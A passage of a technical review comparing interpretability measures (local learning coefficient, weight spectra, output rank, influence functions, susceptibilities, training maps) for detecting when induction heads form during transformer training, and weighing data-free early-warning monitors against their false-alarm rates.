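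These results cover one model and one artificial task, and they are not direct evidence about induction heads. At the final checkpoint, ranking components by LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation dropped to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

### Comparison with weight spectra

| | LLC | Weight spectra |
|---|---|---|
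| Data | Text, targets and gradients | None |
| Computation per checkpoint | Often thousands of gradients | One small decomposition per matrix |
| Single heads | Yes, with separate sampling for each head | Yes |
| Directions that don't affect the loss | Add nothing to the exact LLC | Count like any others |
| Growth of a direction already in use | Leaves the exact LLC unchanged | Changes singular values |

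Estimating the LLC takes much more compute than calculating weight spectra. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint of a model with 3 million parameters. Other runs with fewer chains took about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Estimating the LLC for each of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M at all 154 checkpoints, with the original sampling settings, would process about 160 times as many sequences as training the model did. The QK or OV spectrum for one head at one checkpoint requires only a 64 × 64 decomposition.

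The LLC takes more computation than weight spectra, but it provides information they lack because it depends on the data as well as the weights. A large singular value need not affect the LLC if its direction never affects predictions, and LLCs estimated on different datasets can show that a head matters more for code than for ordinary text. However, the LLC can't detect a mechanism that the model doesn't use on the chosen data.

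Changing the basis of a head's query and key weights does not change the exact LLC, but it can change the usual estimate. For example, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights preserves the model's behaviour and the spectrum of the QK product, but it changes how far the localisation term lets the sampler move in each relevant direction.

Most of the evidence for both kinds of measure is that they change at about the same time as behaviour. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) reports a dip in the effective rank of QK matrices around the time in-context learning emerged in models with at least two layers. A one-layer model failed the task, and the effective rank of its OV matrices rose steadily instead. Like the falls in LLC, the dip coincides with a new ability but doesn't identify an induction head.

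In the two-layer language model, the LLC began to fall at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. The data-free composition score between the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to rise even earlier, during LM2. Like the composition score, the LLC might not have worked as a warning during training, because researchers located its turning point on a smoothed curve of the completed run. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

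## Spectra of head outputs and influence between training examples

The LLC requires text and gradients, so it is hard to mistake for a weight spectrum. The spectrum of a head's outputs is easier to confuse with one because it also consists of the singular values of a matrix for a single head, but that matrix contains the head's outputs on a batch of text, not its weights. Researchers have also used text to measure which training examples affect one another, and this influence changes as induction heads form.

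### The rank of a head's outputs

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measures how much a head's output varies between inputs:

1. Run a checkpoint on 2,000 test sequences. To study induction, use random tokens with the pattern A B … A, ending at the second A.
2. At the last position, record the head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ. Stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per sequence.
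3. Take the matrix's singular values and calculate the exponential of the entropy of their squares.
4. Repeat for each checkpoint and add up the results over training:

I = Σₜ (PRₜ − 1) Δ ln(tokensₜ)

Xu calls the result of step 3 the participation ratio (PR), but it is the squared-entropy rank defined earlier. "Output rank" is a clearer name.

A head's output rank can be 1 even if its OV matrix has full rank. Suppose a head has four dimensions and its value and output weights are both the identity matrix, so its OV matrix has rank 4. Four test sequences each contain a different codeword, and the codewords' vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. If the head attends to the codeword, its outputs are perpendicular and the output rank is 4. If it attends to the first token, which is the same in every sequence, its outputs are identical and the output rank is 1. The output rank can therefore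 jump just because the head attends to a different token.

Output rank also depends on an arbitrary choice of basis, because Xu records the vectors before W_O multiplies them. In the example, multiplying one value dimension by ten and dividing the matching column of W_O by ten would lower the output rank from 4 to 1.18 without changing the model's behaviour.

Xu compared output rank with weights in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the three models from the study of formation dates. Across 640 heads, output rank had a correlation of only 0.32 with the stable rank of the head's output weights. No measure of these weights' spectra correlated more strongly than 0.29 with induction selectivity, the attention ratio Xu uses to identify induction heads. This is one of the few direct comparisons between single-head weight spectra and induction, but it covers only one of a head's four weight matrices.

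### Six training runs of a small model

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds. The training data were children's stories mixed with examples in which a secret code appears and the model must later reproduce it. In the first run, the output rank of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000. The model's accuracy on the codes rose from 5% to 92% over the same steps, so the rise in rank coincided with the new ability and did not clearly precede it.

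In the second run, four different heads stood out, all in the last two layers. The table shows how disabling heads affected accuracy on the codes.

| Heads disabled | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| The four that stood out in this run | 15% | 27% |
| Control heads in the same layers | 85% | 52% |
| The four that stood out in the other run | 84% | 25% |

The signal found heads that mattered in both runs, but it missed important ones in the second. In the second run, disabling the four heads found in the first run did slightly more damage than disabling the four found in the second. Xu concludes that both runs use these first-layer heads, although the paper's summary figure describes such cross-run tests as having no effect. The overlap is surprising because head numbers have no shared meaning between runs that start from different random weights. Xu reports no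 control with other first-layer heads in the second run, so disabling any four might have done the same damage.

In each of the other four runs, the signal picked out five or six heads, all in the last three layers, with some overlap between runs. Xu reports that disabling each run's selected heads also lowered accuracy, but gives detailed figures only for the first two runs.

Xu describes the method as needing no labels, but someone who knows the task has to write the test sequences and choose the position at which to measure the output. The task may not require an induction circuit. All codewords come from a fixed list of 512, so a first-layer head could find one just by recognising which tokens are codewords.

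### Adding a behavioural screen

For larger models, output rank is only the first step of a three-step recipe:

1. Rank all heads by I, the output rank added up over training.
2. Check where each head attends, and keep those with the pattern of interest, such as induction.
3. Disable the selected heads together. Compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers, and with that from disabling every head in those layers.

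The method relies mainly on its second step, the screen for an induction pattern, to find induction heads. In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads had a strong induction pattern, but only three of them ranked in the top 30 by I. A random ranking would put about one in the top 30. Disabling the top six heads by rank lowered accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to 2.1%, whereas disabling the 11 heads that passed the screen lowered it to zero. In the models with about a billion active parameters, general-purpose heads in the first two layers and attention sinks ranked above the induction heads.

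Output rank can be high before a model has learned anything. Xu found that the output rank of first-layer heads in Pythia models starts at about 60, because untrained attention mixes many tokens, and later falls to between 2 and 30. The formula for I sets negative values of PR − 1 to zero, but this step has no effect because PR is never below 1, although Xu says it limits the effect of random initial weights.

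The logarithm in the formula also gives early training a large weight. A head that kept an output rank of 60 from step 1 to step 64 would add 245 to I, while one that kept a rank of 30 from step 1,000 to the end of Pythia's training would add only 144. Xu reports that ordering heads by I still works better than ordering them by the difference between each head's highest and lowest output ranks, the measure used for the 51-million-parameter model.

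The random controls in step 3 can be unreliable too. Pythia 1B got 4% of the induction test right with no heads disabled. When Xu disabled each of eight random sets of heads, matched by layer to the 11 heads that passed a looser screen, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28%. A single random set is therefore a weak control in this model. The controls were much more consistent in OLMo 1B, where accuracy ranged from 0.75% to 1.95% across the eight sets, compared with 1% for the intact model.

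### A lead over induction in 1B models

Xu reports that all ten final induction heads examined in the three models had elevated output rank at or before formation. The most detailed example is head 4 of layer 4 in Pythia 1B.

| Tokens of training text (billions) | Output rank | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
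| 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

With Xu's selectivity threshold of 50, output rank appears to lead selectivity by a factor of 12 (0.54 versus 6.29 billion tokens). Most of this lead comes from the high threshold and the gap between checkpoints. If this was the head that Xu had already found at 2.1 billion tokens in a separate calibration, the lead shrinks to a factor of four. The head's selectivity at 1.07 billion tokens was 3.9, well above the noise level of about 1.5 to 2. If selectivity only has to exceed the noise, output rank led by a single checkpoint.

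The first rise in output rank may not have been a sign of induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head attended less to the correct token than to a typical other position, so something other than induction must have produced its varied output. Its output rank then halved just as induction became detectable.

The evidence from the other models is also limited. Xu used only eight to ten checkpoints per model. At least one of OLMoE's four final induction heads had already passed the threshold by the first public checkpoint, so nobody can observe an earlier signal in such a head.

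A warning signal also needs a low rate of false alarms, which cannot be measured from a sample of heads chosen for their final role. Xu does not report how many heads had an early rise in output rank but never became induction heads. The output rank of future attention sinks also rose early, two to four checkpoints before they formed, compared with one or two for induction heads, so an early rise does not identify which kind of head is forming. Using output rank to detect induction also saves little effort, because the same run of the model on the same sequences gives the attention pattern.

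### Influence between repeated tokens

An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the loss on another. The classical version requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible when some directions in weight space don't affect the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* instead uses the Bayesian influence function:

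influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples, and the covariance is over weights sampled around a checkpoint, as in LLC estimation. If the same changes to the weights raise both losses, the influence is negative, meaning that extra training on one example should lower the loss on the other.

The theory predicts a peak in influence at a transition. Suppose the sampled weights include an old solution and a new one, with a share p in the new one. The switch between them contributes

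p(1 − p) × (difference in ℓᵢ) × (difference in ℓⱼ)

to the covariance. This is largest when p is ½. If the new solution lowers both losses by 2, the contribution is 1 at p = ½ but only 0.19 at p = 0.95. In practice, the sampler stays close to one checkpoint, so it could miss a new solution that is far away.

The study tested the prediction on its own densely checkpointed Pythia-14M. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and no two sequences shared a token. The second halves of different sequences therefore had nothing in common except that a model could predict them by induction. As induction heads formed, the correlation between the losses on these second halves rose sharply, peaked, and then levelled off. Correlations involving the first halves stayed low.

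These comparisons make the signal much more specific to induction than a general fall in rank would be. But the influence began to rise just after the heads' induction scores did, so the signal did not come early.

In the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, influence between repeated tokens in ordinary text began to change much earlier, at step 128 (0.27 billion tokens). The study interprets this as the start of induction. But Li found no sign of previous-token heads in two larger Pythia models during the first half-billion tokens, so the early change may reflect something simpler, such as learning that words tend to recur within a text.

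Influence also helped predict when extra training on induction would be useful. In a 3-million-parameter model, the study gave repeated-pair tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run. Induction heads normally formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming, while extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Extra weight helped when the losses on induction tokens were rapidly becoming more correlated.

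### Susceptibilities

Influence functions relate examples to one another. Susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced, relate examples to parts of the model:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

φ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only one head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on one token in its context, and L is the average loss. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against it. The susceptibility approximates how fast the head's LLC would change if that token became more common in the data.

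Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for many tokens and all 16 heads of the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, then looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer. The first pattern, in which all heads respond alike, accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. The second accounted for less than 2% in each, but it distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs. Someone who didn't already know about the circuit might have dismissed such a small pattern.

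Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked susceptibilities through training. The susceptibilities for repeated pairs of tokens began to rise slowly at around step 2,000, well before most of the increase in prefix matching, and then rapidly at some point before step 10,000. The data-free composition score also began to rise at around step 2,000, so susceptibilities, which take far more compute, gave no clear advantage in timing in this model.

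Susceptibilities may be more useful for finding mechanisms that nobody has described. When Wang and colleagues mapped tokens by their susceptibilities, spaces that followed long runs of other spaces formed a separate group. This suggests that the model had learned to count spaces, although the researchers have not worked out how.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the second pattern of variation to control induction. They identified the tokens most closely associated with the induction circuit and trained new models with these tokens' losses multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models per loss weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

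The models with a weight of 0 would be good controls for a study of weight spectra, because they share the architecture and training text of the normal models. But they could not separate the two halves of the circuit, because the zero weight suppressed previous-token heads as well as induction heads.

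## Data-free monitoring as an early warning

Influence functions and susceptibilities require text, gradients and repeated sampling. A monitor that used only saved weights would need far less computation, and outsiders could run it on any model with public checkpoints. But so far, no weight signal has reliably predicted that a particular kind of attention head was about to form.

### From checkpoints to alarms

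A monitor for individual heads could work as follows:

1. Load each new checkpoint and compute every head's QK and OV products.
2. Calculate a few statistics for each head, such as its effective rank and its composition scores with earlier heads.
3. Subtract the head's own value at step 0, when its weights were random. This value serves as the null.
4. Subtract the median over all heads in the same layer, to remove changes that most heads share.
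5. Divide by the usual size of random fluctuations to get a standardised deviation, zₜ.
6. Add up the deviations over successive checkpoints, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

A common way to do the last step is a cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k stops small fluctuations from building up. If k is 0.5 and h is 5, a head whose statistic jumps by two standard deviations adds 1.5 to the sum at each checkpoint, so the alarm comes at the fourth checkpoint after the jump. At Pythia's regular spacing, that delay can reach 8.4 billion tokens, longer than the whole window in which induction heads form. Lowering the threshold h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

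Subtracting the median can make a head trigger an alarm because the other heads changed, as Li saw with Pythia's previous-token heads.

A real warning can use only the checkpoints that exist at the time, without hindsight about which heads to watch.

### Lead time, false alarms and base rates

Lead time is the step at which the mechanism forms minus the step at which the alarm fires, so it is positive when the alarm comes first. The false-alarm rate is the share of heads that trigger an alarm at some point in the run, out of all heads that never form the mechanism. One minus this rate is the specificity. Both depend on which heads are used for comparison. A monitor for induction might not fire for idle heads but fire for every head that later becomes an attention sink, so a fair test needs both kinds.

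The labels also have to cover the whole training run, because heads change roles. Xu found that one of Pythia 1B's two strongest early induction heads later fell to the threshold for counting as an induction head, so an evaluation that used labels from only the final checkpoint might count a correct alarm for that head as false.

Suppose a model has 384 heads, of which five will become induction heads. The monitor detects 80% of these and fires for 5% of the others:

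true alarms = 0.80 × 5 = 4

false alarms = 0.05 × 379 ≈ 19

Only 4 of the 23 alarms, or 17%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of alarms to be correct.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate per head is hard to achieve, because the monitor tests every head at each checkpoint. If the 154 tests of each head were independent, a 5% chance of a false alarm per test would produce at least one false alarm for almost every head. Keeping the rate at 5% over the whole run would require a chance of about 1 in 3,000 per test. The real requirement is somewhat less strict because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

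The composition score applies to pairs of heads, so it would produce far more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 3,500 unrelated pairs in Pythia-410M.

### Training maps

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) monitored whole networks instead of heads. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, they summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and the mean and variance of their singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics. They call the diagram of these states and transitions a training map.

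The 40 one-layer transformers that learned modular addition all started in one state on the map and reached a low loss in another. Some went there directly, while others passed through one or two states in between. The direct runs generalised soonest. Their weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations when they left the first state, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 in the slower runs.

The branch a run takes might therefore hint early on at when it will generalise, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. They related convergence time to the share of the whole run spent in each state, which they note is not a forecast. Part of the relationship is also unavoidable, since time spent in an intermediate state delays arrival at the final one.

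In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied training maps to language models. They trained 45 new Pythia models, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In the four smaller sizes, the average step of the first change of state ranged from 2,000 to 7,000, which is later than induction heads form in Pythia. In the 160M models, the change came at step 2,000 for every seed. The paper reports that the learning-rate warm-up ended at about the same step, so the schedule may have caused the change.

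Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early transitions may be too uniform across seeds to show any link with circuits. If every run changes state at step 2,000 and forms induction heads near step 1,000, there is no variation to correlate. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to test whether the two are connected.

The maps were more useful for detecting runs that went wrong. Two of the ten 410M runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their maps departed from those of the other runs long before their benchmark scores fell. In these two runs, the spread of the singular values first rose abnormally, then dropped sharply as performance collapsed. Maps fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also identified the two bad runs, so a team could perhaps calibrate such a monitor on smaller models.

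Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which is too late for a practical forecast. The statistics also pool the weights of the whole network, so they cannot show which head changed.

### A spectral gap in the weight updates

A monitor can also analyse the changes between checkpoints. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) studied two-layer transformers that learned modular arithmetic. Xu took the last 20 changes in the attention weights, treated each as one long vector, and calculated the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues of the resulting 20 × 20 matrix show how strongly the weights have recently moved in each of the main directions of change. The warning sign is a narrowing gap between the second and third eigenvalues.

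| Networks | Runs | Runs with a decline | Average factor of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Same tasks, no weight decay | 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Tasks that did not grok, with weight decay | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tasks that did not grok, no weight decay | 6 | 0 | 1.1 |

The gap separates the two outcomes well, declining in all 12 grokking runs and only 1 of the 24 controls. But 18 of the controls had no weight decay, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in weight decay. Among the six controls with the same weight decay as the grokking runs, the gap declined in one.

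This result also doesn't establish a lead time, because the factor compares the gap early in training with the gap after grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* measured the decline only up to the grokking step, in six networks trained on Dyck and SCAN, and found that the gap shrank by factors of 4.5 to 50. In the two runs with the most closely spaced checkpoints, the gap oscillated as it shrank, so a monitor would have to distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary one.

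A smaller step size could produce the same signal. The eigenvalues scale with the square of the update length, so making every update 6.3 times shorter without changing its direction would shrink the gap 40-fold. Ratios of eigenvalues would avoid this problem.

The signal doesn't identify a particular head either. About 14% of each leading direction lay in any one head, barely more than the 12.5% expected if it were spread evenly over all eight. To find out what these directions did, Xu had to shift the weights along them and run the model on every pair of numbers.

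### Warnings that need data or gradients

Several rival signals claim longer leads. The commutator defect measures whether the order of two training batches matters. Starting from the same weights, take one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and call the result θ_AB. Repeat in the opposite order to get θ_BA. The defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ ‖η g_B‖)

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights. If the gradient does not change from place to place, the order makes no difference and D is zero. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes through the model.

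*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that the defect rose before grokking in 11 of 12 networks that learned SCAN and in at least 14 of 15 that learned Dyck. The rise came 200 to 112,000 steps before grokking, but the length of this lead depends heavily on how grokking is defined. The table shows three Dyck runs with the same learning rate.

| Random seed | Alarm | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy stays above 98% for three checks |
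|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

The average lead is 800 steps by the first definition and about 4,700 by the second. The alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, so it did not indicate which run would grok first.

The paper also finds that lead time grows more than proportionally with the time to grok, and presents this as a general law. An alarm that always fired at step 1,000 would produce the same pattern. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and 9,000 steps for one that grokked at step 10,000, so five times the training would give nine times the lead.

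The false-alarm rate is unclear. The paper reports no false positives because none of its six control networks grokked, but a false alarm is a rise in the defect without grokking. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well above the tenfold increase the alarm requires. The alarm also requires the defect to exceed a fixed minimum, which may have prevented some false alarms.

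*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses a ratio of distances between the network's internal vectors. The ratio rises when inputs with the same answer move closer together and inputs with different answers move apart. In eight transformers that learned modular multiplication, it reached 2.5 times its baseline an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%. A fall in the overall size of the weights, which can be detected without data, came about 450 steps afterward.

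The ratio requires held-out inputs and their correct answers, which are enough to measure test accuracy directly. In the similar transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, accuracy passed 50% about 1,060 steps before it reached 95%, so the ratio may have risen when generalisation was already visible. Every network in the eight-seed test eventually generalised, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

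Golwala's results also show that a threshold can transfer poorly between tasks. In a single network that learned to combine permutations, weight size fell 12,600 steps before grokking instead of after it.

### Naming what has changed

An alarm only shows that something has changed. To identify the new mechanism, researchers need to interpret the weights or run tests on the model.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, a method that infers what heads do without running the model. It expresses a head's OV matrix in terms of tokens, as the copying test does, and checks it against a list of token pairs that illustrate an operation, such as "France" and "Paris" for naming capitals. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among those the head promotes most strongly for the first. Elhelo and Geva count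 a head as performing the operation if it scores at least 15%, a cut-off they chose partly by comparison with random heads.

The MAPS paper tested 20 operations in six language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for most operations correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads promoted when the model ran. In one model, disabling the heads that MAPS linked to naming capitals lowered accuracy on that task from 97% to zero, whereas disabling random heads lowered it only to 95%.

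MAPS can identify a copying head but not an induction head, because it does not use the QK matrix, which determines when the head copies. It may also work poorly early in training, since Conjecture found that the tokens linked to Pythia's OV matrices did not stabilise until late.

A general-purpose language model can analyse both matrices. In November 2026, Kundu gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English (*Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026). Each transformer had 24 heads, and Kundu removed the embedding and output matrices. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run any part of the network. For each model, Kundu asked Claude five times to identify the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the training language.

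Each transformer had one head that clearly performed induction in behavioural tests, and Claude named it in all 15 attempts. Every head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. However, it often named too many heads. For the Python model, it named the same four each time, and only one of them passed the behavioural threshold. Its F1 score, which combines the share of named heads that are correct with the share of correct heads it named, averaged 0.70 for induction heads and 0.78 for previous-token heads. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer.

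In every attempt, Claude formed QK and OV products, examined their spectra and compared composition scores with those of random matrices, although nobody had told it which method to use. It was much worse at inferring the training data and answered "English" all 15 times. In the study that Kundu replicated, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified all three languages and listed exactly the right copying heads for its own set of models.

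These results show that an AI system can name a known mechanism from the weights of a finished model, but not that it could give a warning. Kundu told Claude which kinds of head to look for, and the experiment included no untrained transformers, so it is unknown how often Claude would report induction heads in a model that had none. The 15 attempts cost about $21. At that price, one attempt at each of 154 checkpoints would cost about $215 for a model with only 7 million parameters.

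### A decisive test for induction

None of the studies above meets all the requirements for a strict test of data-free monitoring on induction heads.

Checkpoints would have to be close together to show whether spectral changes come before induction. The PolyPythias runs provide enough seeds to test whether the two coincide, but their checkpoints have the same gaps as the original suite's. Even the 100-step spacing in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* could be too coarse to show a short lead. Saving a 160M model every 20 steps up to step 2,000 would give 100 checkpoints and take about 65 gigabytes per run.

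The best controls would be models with the same architecture that cannot learn induction from their training. The models that Wang and Murfet trained without the loss on induction-related tokens come close. The restriction has to apply from the start, because *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that induction continued to develop even when 95% of the training examples were masked for 100 steps while it was emerging. Researchers would also have to confirm with behavioural tests that no induction heads formed in the controls.

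A few control runs can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If none of ten control runs triggers an alarm, the true rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 59 runs without an alarm, which would be practical only with small models.

Researchers should choose the statistic and threshold using separate runs, then publish their plan before training the test models. Otherwise the threshold can depend on the outcome. For example, one entropy threshold for grokking was an average of values measured at grokking. Li's search for an earlier signature followed a fixed plan, which makes its failure to find one more convincing.

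The monitor would also have to outperform a behavioural probe that runs the model on 100 repeated sequences of 100 tokens, which takes less than 0.2% of the computation in one Pythia training step. Each method should register a detection when its signal first leaves the range seen in the controls. The monitor would pass if it flagged the right heads before the probe did in most seeds and rarely raised an alarm in the controls. Its alarms should also shift with the onset of induction when the batch or context size changes.

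If the two signals appeared together, there would be no reason to use the monitor for induction. But the result would show that weights can reveal a mechanism as it forms, which would matter for mechanisms that have no probe.

### When nobody knows what to test for

The case for data-free monitoring is strongest when the mechanism is unknown. Elhelo and Geva point out that studying a head on chosen inputs can miss some of what the head does, and that running the model on its whole training set takes a lot of compute, or is impossible if the data are not public. A weight monitor avoids both problems because it needs no inputs.

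But an alarm without a label is hard to act on. In the worked example, 19 of the 23 flagged heads would not be forming the mechanism of interest, and researchers would not know which behaviour to test in the other four. Heads that become attention sinks or change roles could also trigger alarms. The two failed PolyPythias runs are easier to handle, because a team can return to an earlier checkpoint without knowing exactly what went wrong. An unfamiliar mechanism may be harmless or useful, so stopping training at every alarm makes little sense.

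Researchers could still use alarms to decide when to save checkpoints more often and which heads to examine closely. With the assumed error rates, examining the 23 flagged heads instead of all 384 would find four of the five that matter, whereas 23 heads chosen at random would include 0.3 of them on average. Nobody has yet measured these error rates for a monitor of attention heads in a language model.
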